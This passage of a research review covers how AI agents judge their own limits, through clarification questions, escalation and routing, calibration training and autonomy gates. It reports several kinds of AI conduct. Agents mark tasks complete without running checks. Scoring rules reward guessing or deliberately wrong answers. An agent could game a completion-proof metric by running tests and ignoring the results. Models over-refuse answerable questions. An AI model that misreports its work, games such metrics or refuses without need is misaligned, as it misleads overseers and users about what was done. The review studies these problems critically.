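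With these numbers, a useful question in a task with four blockers earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point, or 0.55, and a useless one loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of a useful question is above about 15%, because $0.1/(0.55+0.1) \approx 0.15$. A company whose engineers dislike interruptions would need a larger penalty.

On 30 held-out tasks of each kind, the trained model had higher precision and recall and solved more of the tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks did the same on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it could not resolve alone. That may be right, but every task in the benchmark has something missing, so a model could also improve by learning that there is always something to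 ask about. The scores don't measure how often it would ask unnecessary questions when the specification is complete.

Another approach uses a separate component to ask questions. *CONTRA* (2026) adds a step that searches widely for possible questions about a programming task, then discards the unnecessary ones. With the same language model, it found more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands did.

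In *JARVISBENCH*, Chen and Chen (2026) had a second model watch an agent and consult a simulated user when a decision depended on the user's wishes. With Claude Opus 5 as the worker, the average score on 20 tasks rose from 58 to 78 out of 100, with fewer than one question per task. This gain shows how much a well-timed question can help, but not that the worker would have failed to ask, because the user was unavailable in the comparison runs. The benefit also depends on whether the worker makes use of the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 5 points from a similar number of questions.

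### Scores, instructions and enforced routing

If agents ask too little because they don't know their weak areas, telling them what those areas are should help. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 16 models. Each model first answered up to 5,000 questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. A domain counted as weak if the model scored below its own median there.

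The models then worked on two-part tasks, with each part from a different domain. For each part, a model could answer alone, use a tool or defer. Wang's confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that the model answered alone and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own scores | 0.600 |
| Own scores supplied | 0.605 |
| Own scores plus an instruction on how to use them | 0.514 |
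| An outside program enforces routing based on the scores | 0.143 |

Supplying the scores made no difference, the instruction helped somewhat, and enforced routing cut the rate by 76%. Wang concludes that the models' main problem is control rather than monitoring, and that developers should enforce limits from outside instead of relying on better self-knowledge.

The second row supports this conclusion better than the last row does. The routing lowers the rate of confident failure almost by definition, because a model cannot fail on a part it is not allowed to attempt. In a breakdown covering 11 of the models and all domains, the share of parts done alone fell from 89.8% to 45.7%, and the share done alone and wrong fell from 57.4% to 24.7%. If the program had held back the same number of parts at random, the share done alone and wrong would still have fallen to about 29%. Most of the improvement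 therefore came from attempting fewer parts, and little of it from better choices about which parts to hold back.

A model can still be right to attempt less if someone else does the work better. Of the parts the model sent elsewhere, 39% were ones it would not have failed. Wang checked 540 escalated parts and found that the human or tool that received them was right only half the time. If that rate holds for all escalated parts, routing raised the share of all parts done correctly from 37% to 47%. With a helper that is right 80% of the time, the share would reach 62%. Both gains are much smaller than one might expect from a 76% cut in failures.

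Wang also reports that routing by domain works better than routing by the model's confidence in each answer. When both methods escalate equally often, the confident failure rate is zero for domain routing and about 0.3 for confidence routing. But this rate counts only failures in weak domains, which are exactly the domains that domain routing escalates, so domain routing would score zero however many mistakes the model made elsewhere.

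The finding that scores alone don't help seems to conflict with DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, in which a stated accuracy changed every model's behaviour. One difference is that their hints described the particular case, while Wang's scores described a whole domain. A model given a low score for spatial reasoning may still predict, rightly or wrongly, that it can solve a particular puzzle.

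Most of the models Wang tested are open and now old, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model, so the result may not hold for current agents. About 28% of the results for task parts were missing because of technical failures, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the effect of routing from 76% to about 56%. The paper's text gives the highest confident failure rate without information as 0.937, but its main results table gives 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3. Twenty people who tried the tasks had no confident failures, but they also answered nearly all the earlier questions correctly, so they had few limits to act on.

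### Handing over in the middle of a task

An agent usually learns more about its chances of success as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as a stopping problem, in which a small model decides at every step whether to continue or pass the task to a stronger one.

The small model starts with a probability of success, $B_0$, from its past record. Each step produces a signal $e_t$, such as how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over possible next words. A record of past runs shows how common each signal is in runs that succeed and in runs that fail. The probability is then updated through its log-odds:

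$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \log\frac{B_{t-1}}{1-B_{t-1}} + \lambda(e_t)$$

where $\lambda(e_t)$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the signal is in a successful run than in a failing one. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success has odds of 3 to 2. A signal twice as common in failing runs halves the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A second such signal brings them to 3 to 8, or 27%.

If the only alternative to handing over now were to finish alone, the model should hand over when

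$$B_t < q - \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{error}}} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

where $q$ is the stronger model's chance of being right, $\kappa$ is the cost of each step and $T-t$ is the number of steps left. At the last step the final term vanishes, leaving the escalation rule for an imperfect helper.

This formula makes the model hand over too early because it doesn't account for what the model might learn from the next few signals. In Shaikh's simulation, runs lasted 40 steps, the small model succeeded 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and handing over counted as 0.15 of an error. The formula sets the first threshold at 83%, well above the starting probability of 60%, so the small model handed over 62% of tasks after a single signal.

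The best policy is found by working backward from the last step, comparing the penalty for handing over now with the average penalty after one more signal. The penalty for another step was only 0.002 of that for an error, so this policy put off handing over unless success looked very unlikely. Its threshold for handing over stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, where it jumped to 75%. It answered 96.0% of tasks correctly and handed over 40%, while the simple formula answered 93.4% correctly and handed over 68%.

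This depends on $B_t$ being accurate. Suppose that at the last step a model's true chance of being right is 30% but its estimate is 80%. Since 80% is above the 75% threshold, it answers alone, for an average loss of 0.70 of an error. Handing over would have meant a loss of 0.25 of an error. Shaikh proves that, for decisions that use the simple formula's threshold, the average extra loss is at most $c_{\text{error}}$ times the average gap between the estimated and true chances.

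Changing the threshold cannot correct a belief that is confidently wrong. When Shaikh gave 30% of failing runs the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the disguised failures looked safe. Someone who monitored only how often the system asked for help would have thought it was improving.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) would not rule out poor decisions either, because the model's estimates may not distinguish failing runs from successful ones, as with Forecaster B in the ten-task example. Shaikh therefore recommends training the estimate to minimise the Brier score.

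In a small but encouraging test on real models, Shaikh paired the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 short programming tasks. Alone, the smaller model solved 62% of the tasks and the larger solved 81%. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the pair solved 75%. The smaller model handed 37% of tasks to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through its answer. When it finished its answer before deciding whether to hand over, the pair generated about 40% more text for the same accuracy.

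The pair generated about as much text as the small model did alone, but used more computation because the larger model needs several times as much per word. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so it helped less on hard tasks than a fixed $q$ implies. The test did not include the policy that works backward from the last step.

Longer tasks may be harder. The estimate in this test separated successes from failures better as the answer grew, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, however, confidence in unfinished software patches fell about equally on successes and failures. An agent that handed over its work when that confidence fell below a threshold would have handed over good and bad runs alike.

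### How often deployed agents ask

Sources differ on how often deployed agents stop to ask. The software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex tasks in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns and a human interrupted in 7.1%.

Claude's reasons for stopping are more informative than how often it stops. In 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval for an action (11%). None of these reasons is doubt about whether it can do the task. The list is not exhaustive and Claude classified the reasons itself, but it suggests that Claude asks mainly about what the user wants and the environment it is working in. When humans interrupted,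 the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, some of which Claude could presumably have asked for.

Independent data give a less favourable picture. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. About 69% involved Claude Code, and the rest came from agents such as Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted almost an hour, yet the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7% with corrections, rejections or reports of failure.

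These findings may be compatible, because Cosmic's figure covers only the most complex tasks, while Baumann and colleagues looked at all tasks. The developers who shared their logs are also early adopters, and many are particular about how they want things done. They would have made some of their corrections no matter how many questions the agent asked.

Neither source shows whether agents ask questions at the right moments. The SWE-chat logs could help answer this, since they record both the agents' questions and the users' reactions. Researchers could compare turns of similar difficulty and check whether users correct the work less often when the agent asked first. They could also check whether the agent's reasoning before a user-reported failure contained doubts that it never told the user about. The logs include the agent's reasoning for more than 6,600 sessions.

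## Training models to know their limits

Trinh and colleagues taught a model to ask better questions, and Xuan and colleagues made search agents' confidence more accurate. Each team had to add a special reward, because ordinary training mostly rewards right answers. Researchers disagree about what models learn from such rewards and how far that learning carries over to new tasks.

### Why ordinary training rewards a guess

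*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks use the same rule. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that admits it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

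The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, also causes errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. But models are often well calibrated at this stage. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterward.

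Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. This is the contract model in reverse, since the examiner picks the threshold and works out the penalty from it. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

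Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both can reliably answer 60 of the questions and could only guess at the other 40. One guesses and gets 10 of those right, while the other answers "I don't know" to all 40.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score with a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

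A developer who kept whichever model had the higher ordinary score would keep the one that guesses.

When the confidence threshold is stated, a model can adapt to it, answering more questions at 50% than at 90%. Researchers can then check whether its error rates change as they should, without asking it for a probability. But the new scoring only removes an incentive to guess, and the model still has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

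### Rewards for honest confidence

A more direct method is to reward accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question, write an analysis of its uncertainty and state a confidence $q$. The reward was $o-(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Xuan and colleagues later adapted this reward for search agents. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

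$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the model reports its true chance of being right, so an honest report scores highest. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports honestly is called a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking penalties are not proper. Using the plain distance between $q$ and $o$, for example, would train models to exaggerate. A model with a 40% chance would lose $0.4 + 0.2q$ on average, so it would do best to report 0%. With a 60% chance, it would do best to report 100%.

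A proper penalty can still give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic penalty, another common choice, is proper but has no upper limit. A model that has a 50% chance of being right, and honestly says so, loses 0.69 points to the penalty, more than the 0.5 points it earns on average for its answer. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward does not create this incentive.

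They trained on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require two supplied paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
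| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Rewarding the model only for right answers left it unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and worsened its calibration on datasets other than HotpotQA. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21, so the model's confidence did not match its success rate. But AUROC was almost as high as on HotpotQA, which means the model could still rank its answers by how likely they were to be right.

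Transfer was weaker when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other datasets, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10 to 0.25. Even the model trained on HotpotQA often gave mutually exclusive answers a total confidence of more than 100% when it answered a question from an unfamiliar dataset several times.

### What ten models learned to track

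Better scores don't show what a model has learned to rely on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated this by training ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data, for example training models on surgery and pharmacology and testing them on ophthalmology. Instead of having the models state their confidence in words, they used a probe, a simple formula with learned weights, to turn each model's final activations into a number. Training adjusted both the probe and the model.

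The researchers compared this number with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency is how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. With four options, of which A is right:

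| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on A, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on B, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each | 0.25 | 0 |

After training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 on the held-out topics. Before training, it was only 0.04 for the confidence models stated in words. Some of the difference may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of using the models' stated confidence.

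In science and medicine, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Arithmetic probably differed because the held-out topic, multiplication by a single digit, was very similar to training topics such as multiplication by larger numbers, while medical topics such as ophthalmology and surgery are less alike.

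Yax and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on one subject and testing them on several. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed their accuracy on arithmetic questions but their consistency on science and medicine questions. When they were trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency on every test set. Among individual questions, the less a question resembled the nearest training questions, the more closely the model's confidence followed its consistency rather than its accuracy.

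The models also learned to track consistency first. In science and medicine, they learned to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions. When attached to the middle of the network, the probe still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so it had not simply copied the spread of probabilities from the model's output.

A model that relies on consistency to judge its answers will miss the errors it makes every time. In the table above, it would be equally confident in the first two rows, although it is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. Qwen3.5-9B expressed high confidence on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong. It also never predicted a success rate below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, though its true rate on those questions was close to zero. Consistency is much better at catching errors that vary between attempts,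 such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave.

Asking the same question several times has the same weakness. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, collected three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models. All three matched the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than this agreement did (AUROC of about 0.95 versus 0.78). Stated confidence may therefore reflect more than consistency, but 17 errors are too few to be sure.

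Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer learns by seeing which topics the model does well on. An observer can also estimate consistency by asking the model the same question repeatedly, but the model can estimate it before answering even once.

The study is limited because its models were small and could not reason before answering, and because the trained versions could no longer answer questions at all. A larger model that works through a problem first might notice an error that it would make consistently if it answered immediately.

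### Whether models can learn where their knowledge ends

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models without tools have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by storing more facts, and much less by learning which facts they lack. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a position paper from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, they conjecture that teaching a model which facts it lacks is inherently difficult because the model may not have the information needed to separate its true beliefs from its false ones.

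In the studies Yona and colleagues review, AUROC for factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 of 100 questions right. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model would have to withhold 39 of its 75 right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. At 0.85, it would have to withhold about 21. The number of right answers withheld becomes small only at about 0.95.

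This conjecture suggests a limit to what Kalai and colleagues' remedy could achieve. A penalty for errors should remove many wrong answers and few right ones if models guess mainly because guessing is rewarded, but it will make them withhold many of both if they can't tell which answers are wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts, Yona and colleagues find that models avoid errors by refusing many questions, including ones they could have answered. They also cite work in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations, but not to hallucinations.

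This evidence shows that awareness has been hard to improve, but it doesn't rule out improvement. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers expect better methods to find a signal of truth inside models. At the AUROC of 0.95 that Meyer and colleagues measured, few right answers would be lost, but their trivia questions were easier than questions about the obscure facts that concern Yona and colleagues.

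Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model each trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked whether it knew the answer. To train it, they made many copies with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies, repeating this over many generations. A copy scored one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matched whether that answer was right. If a copy has probability $p$ of answering correctly, its average total is $2p$ if it says yes and 1 if it says no, so saying yes is better only when $p$ is above one half. A deliberately wrong answer never scores more than a right one.

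The shares in this table follow from the study's published results. The last column, $d'$, measures how far apart they are, with 0 for no difference:

| Model | Claimed to know, of questions it got right | Claimed to know, of questions it got wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
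| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |

On this measure, the trained model scored slightly higher than much larger ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 93% of the questions right, and its few errors may be harder to recognise than the many errors the small model made.

The improvement also carried over to a new format, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. In another test, Park and colleagues taught a model facts about fictional events and then trained its self-knowledge only on ordinary trivia. Its $d'$ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

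These results show that training can improve a model's awareness of a knowledge boundary, but AUROC reached only about 0.75, near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues consider inadequate. The results are also compatible with Yax and colleagues' findings, because a model that had learned to judge how consistent its own answers are could do so for fictional facts too. Park and colleagues could distinguish this from awareness of a knowledge boundary by checking whether their trained model assigns low confidence to wrong answers that it gives every time.

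*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids the problem by choosing a different goal. Yona also co-authored this study, which follows the position paper's proposal that a model should at least report its uncertainty faithfully. "I'm fairly sure" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, whether or not it is true.

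During training, a model gave several answers to a question with a confidence for each sentence, and earned more when that confidence matched how often its other answers agreed. The reward also covered correctness and calibration. The model then estimated what share of its confidence figures were faithful. If the true share was $F$ and its estimate was $\hat F$, the researchers calculated

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

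and multiplied the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1+Z$ for answers that were more faithful than average. For an answer with a true share of 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 1.99, and an estimate of 0.2 gives 1.64.

On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, this raised Qwen3-8B's average over ten datasets from 0.54 to 0.83, although the researchers trained it on only one. Without the multiplier, the average was 0.51. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to help. The multiplier helped Llama 3.1 8B less, raising its score from 0.77 to 0.84.

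This is a large gain, but a perfectly faithful model would still state its consistent errors with full confidence. Faithfulness can also diverge from truth in practice. The multiplier worsened the Brier score comparing the model's consistency with its accuracy from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama, but improved it from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen. The study supports Yona and colleagues' claim that models can learn to report their uncertainty, but leaves open whether they can learn to detect errors they make with confidence.

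### From questions to long tasks

Most of this work tests models on single questions, and Park and colleagues leave agents to future research. They note that an agent must assess what it can do as well as what it knows, and that the outcome of a long series of steps is hard to predict.

A confidence signal based on consistency would catch some agent failures but miss others. Suppose an agent tries to fix two bugs ten times each. It fixes the first on five attempts and fails in a different way on each of the others. On the second, it makes the same wrong assumption and writes the same faulty patch every time. The signal would warn the user about the first bug but wrongly reassure them about the second. Assunção's finding that a model often solves an issue on one run and fails it on another suggests that the first kind of failure is common. The failures in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, where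 agents filled gaps in their instructions with wrong assumptions, may often be of the second kind.

Consistency is also harder to measure in long tasks. Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but two correct code patches may have no line in common. Each extra attempt may also take hours of computing time instead of a fraction of a second.

Training data are also scarce. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions, and Yax and colleagues used about 100,000 for medicine and for arithmetic. Few developers have that many long tasks with reliable grades. Since the models in Yax and colleagues' study learned to track consistency first, training on a small number of tasks might teach an agent little else. Accuracy tracking might work for a company whose agent fixes similar bugs every day, but it would be least reliable when the agent gets an unfamiliar job.

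The record can also go out of date. Yona and colleagues point out that training a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it knows teaches it false uncertainty. The same could happen to an agent that learned its limits from old results and then became more skilled.

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule would be easier to apply to agents. They suggest adding it to SWE-bench, where an agent could then decline a bug without losing points. But an agent that distinguished its successes from its failures as poorly as GPT-5.2-Codex did in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment would have to decline nearly every bug to avoid losing points, even at a 50% confidence threshold.

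### Whether trained doubt is just a manner of speaking

Training can also teach a model to sound uncertain in the right places without assessing its own state. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. This habit would improve its scores, because models know less about rare things, but the model would also hedge wrongly on a rare subject it knew well.

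Some evidence suggests that trained confidence is more than a matter of style. Damani and colleagues found that asking an ordinarily trained model to write about its uncertainty cut its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward achieved 0.09 even when told to leave out this analysis, so most of the improvement did not depend on writing it. In Yax and colleagues' study, the confidence was never expressed in words, so style could not explain it.

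Park and colleagues' fictional facts are also evidence against a simple rule about rare subjects, because the model's original training text could not have made one invented event more familiar than another. However, they taught the model only half of the facts, and it answered about half of the test questions correctly. If the test included both halves, the model may have recognised questions it had seen before.

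A model's stated confidence depends partly on the wording of the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues used differently worded but equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For 4% to 9% of answers, it crossed an 80% threshold. An agent that acts only above such a threshold would sometimes act or stop because of the prompt's wording.

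Natural-sounding doubt is especially weak evidence that a model knows its limits. In Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' system, a separate model rewrites each answer to add hedges that match the answer's confidence scores. Human judges strongly preferred these hedges to those from an earlier method, finding them more natural and helpful. But the hedges are only as informative as the scores, and a reader could not tell from the tone if the scores were wrong.

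Researchers could test whether an agent's confidence follows its current ability by changing that ability and keeping the tasks and prompts the same. For example, they could train the agent to be worse at one programming language. If its confidence follows its ability, its confidence should fall for that language and stay about the same for the others. If the agent has only learned which tasks call for a cautious tone, its confidence should barely change even though its success rate drops.

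## Making autonomy depend on tests of self-knowledge

Training may improve an agent's self-knowledge without making it good enough to rely on. The agent's owner can test for this and let the result decide how much the agent may do alone. An autonomy gate is a rule that lets an agent act without approval only after it has met a stated test. Proposed gates use three kinds of evidence:

- **Past outcomes.** An outcome gate opens once the agent has a good enough record on similar tasks.
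- **Measured self-knowledge.** A self-knowledge gate opens once tests show that the agent can tell which tasks it will get right, or that it asks for help at the right times.
- **Confidence at each step.** A confidence gate opens or closes for a single action, depending on how sure the agent is about it.

If an agent files 97% of invoices correctly, an outcome gate with a 95% pass mark would let it file every invoice alone, including the 3% it gets wrong. A confidence gate could hold back some of those, but only if the agent is less sure about them than about the rest. A self-knowledge gate tests whether the agent is less sure about the invoices it gets wrong, before anyone relies on its confidence.

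Confidence gates are already common. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, lists low confidence, sensitive data and irreversible operations among the usual triggers for stopping an agent and calling a human. Proposals for "earned autonomy", in which an agent gains freedom over time, mostly use outcome gates.

### Autonomy earned by results

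*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels by the role of the user:

1. **Operator:** the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the tasks.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and feedback.
4. **Approver:** the user only clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions.
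5. **Observer:** the user can read a log and press an off switch.

The essay treats the level of autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. It proposes that a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue certificates that cap an agent's level of autonomy in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the certifier would run private tests. A new tool or environment would require renewal.

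Such a certificate shows how much an agent involves its user, but not whether it deserves its autonomy. The essay's method for finding an agent's level comes closer to showing that. The agent first works alone, and testers then allow more user involvement in each round until it reaches a required success rate. An agent that asks at the right moments should need fewer rounds, but the method scores only the final results, so it can't separate that judgement from skill at the task.

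*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives rules for moving between levels of autonomy, which are set separately for each of an agent's skills. The agent begins by observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then prepares outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally works alone under monitoring. The main evidence is the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To advance beyond drafting, the agent needs a correction rate below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. It must also pass an automatic quality check, if a reliable one exists, and a person must authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if the correction rate rises too far or the inputs become too unfamiliar.

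This is an outcome gate too, and its main measure depends on the reviewers. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean a reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting test cases to find out. The promotion rule also requires the correction rate to fall, so a skill that the agent performs without corrections from the start could never qualify. Weber and Taneja work at the company Pheo. Their small pilot compared ways of improving outputs but did not test whether promoted agents performed well with more autonomy.

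Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, add a measure that bears on self-knowledge. Across 45 sessions with one developer, a coding agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code. For 58% of them, it had run no check between the edit and the mark. The work may still have been correct, but nothing in the record supported the agent's claim that it was complete.

One untested proposal sets five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. Agents would be demoted automatically if the evidence worsened. Several agents could build on one another's work without step-by-step approval only if at least 95% of their completion claims had independent proof, compared with 42% in the sessions studied. The prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so an agent could currently meet the target by running tests and ignoring the results. Even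 if that were fixed, the measure would reward agents for checking their work, which is useful but doesn't require them to know their limits.

### How conformal prediction decides when to ask

A confidence gate needs a threshold, and a fixed figure such as 80% works badly for an agent that is always 90% sure. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives the threshold from past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model.

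In one of their examples, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot then decides whether to ask as follows:

1. The researchers collect calibration cases and mark the right option in each.
2. They give each case a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little chance.
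3. They sort the $N$ scores and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the error allowance. With 99 cases and an allowance of 10%, this is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cutoff $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$. If exactly one remains, it acts. If more than one remains, it asks a human to choose.

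Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with at least 30% confidence. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 40%, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the robot acts.

The method works because a new case from the same source as the 99 is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when scored alongside them. Its score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99, in which case the options the robot keeps include the right one.

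This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but the robot then asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, still met an 85% target for correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a version of Google's PaLM 2. In another test, a robot arm sorted food according to preferences that the researchers had only partly revealed. It asked for help at least once in 92% of trials and succeeded in 74%, close to the target of 75%. A robot that never asked succeeded in 38%.

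The 90% guarantee covers all cases together, not the actions the robot takes alone. Suppose the robot asks for help in 80 cases out of 100 and acts alone in 20. If all ten permitted errors fall among those 20, half of its unsupervised actions are wrong and the guarantee still holds. An owner who cares about confident failures has to measure them separately. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, the human answers faithfully, and the robot sees its surroundings correctly and carries out the step it chose.

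*CommCP* (2026) extends the method to messages between robots that explore together. It also cites an earlier system that used the method to decide when a robot had looked around enough to answer a question.

### Qualifying a threshold before use

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, come closest to a self-knowledge gate. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence. Under the proposed policy, verdicts above a threshold would stand and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the combination is

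$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where $c$ is the share of verdicts accepted without review, $a$ is their accuracy, and $a_h$ is the clinician's accuracy on the others.

The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, picking the one that required the least review while beating the target by five percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above the target. A system that failed could not adjust its threshold and try again on the same cases.

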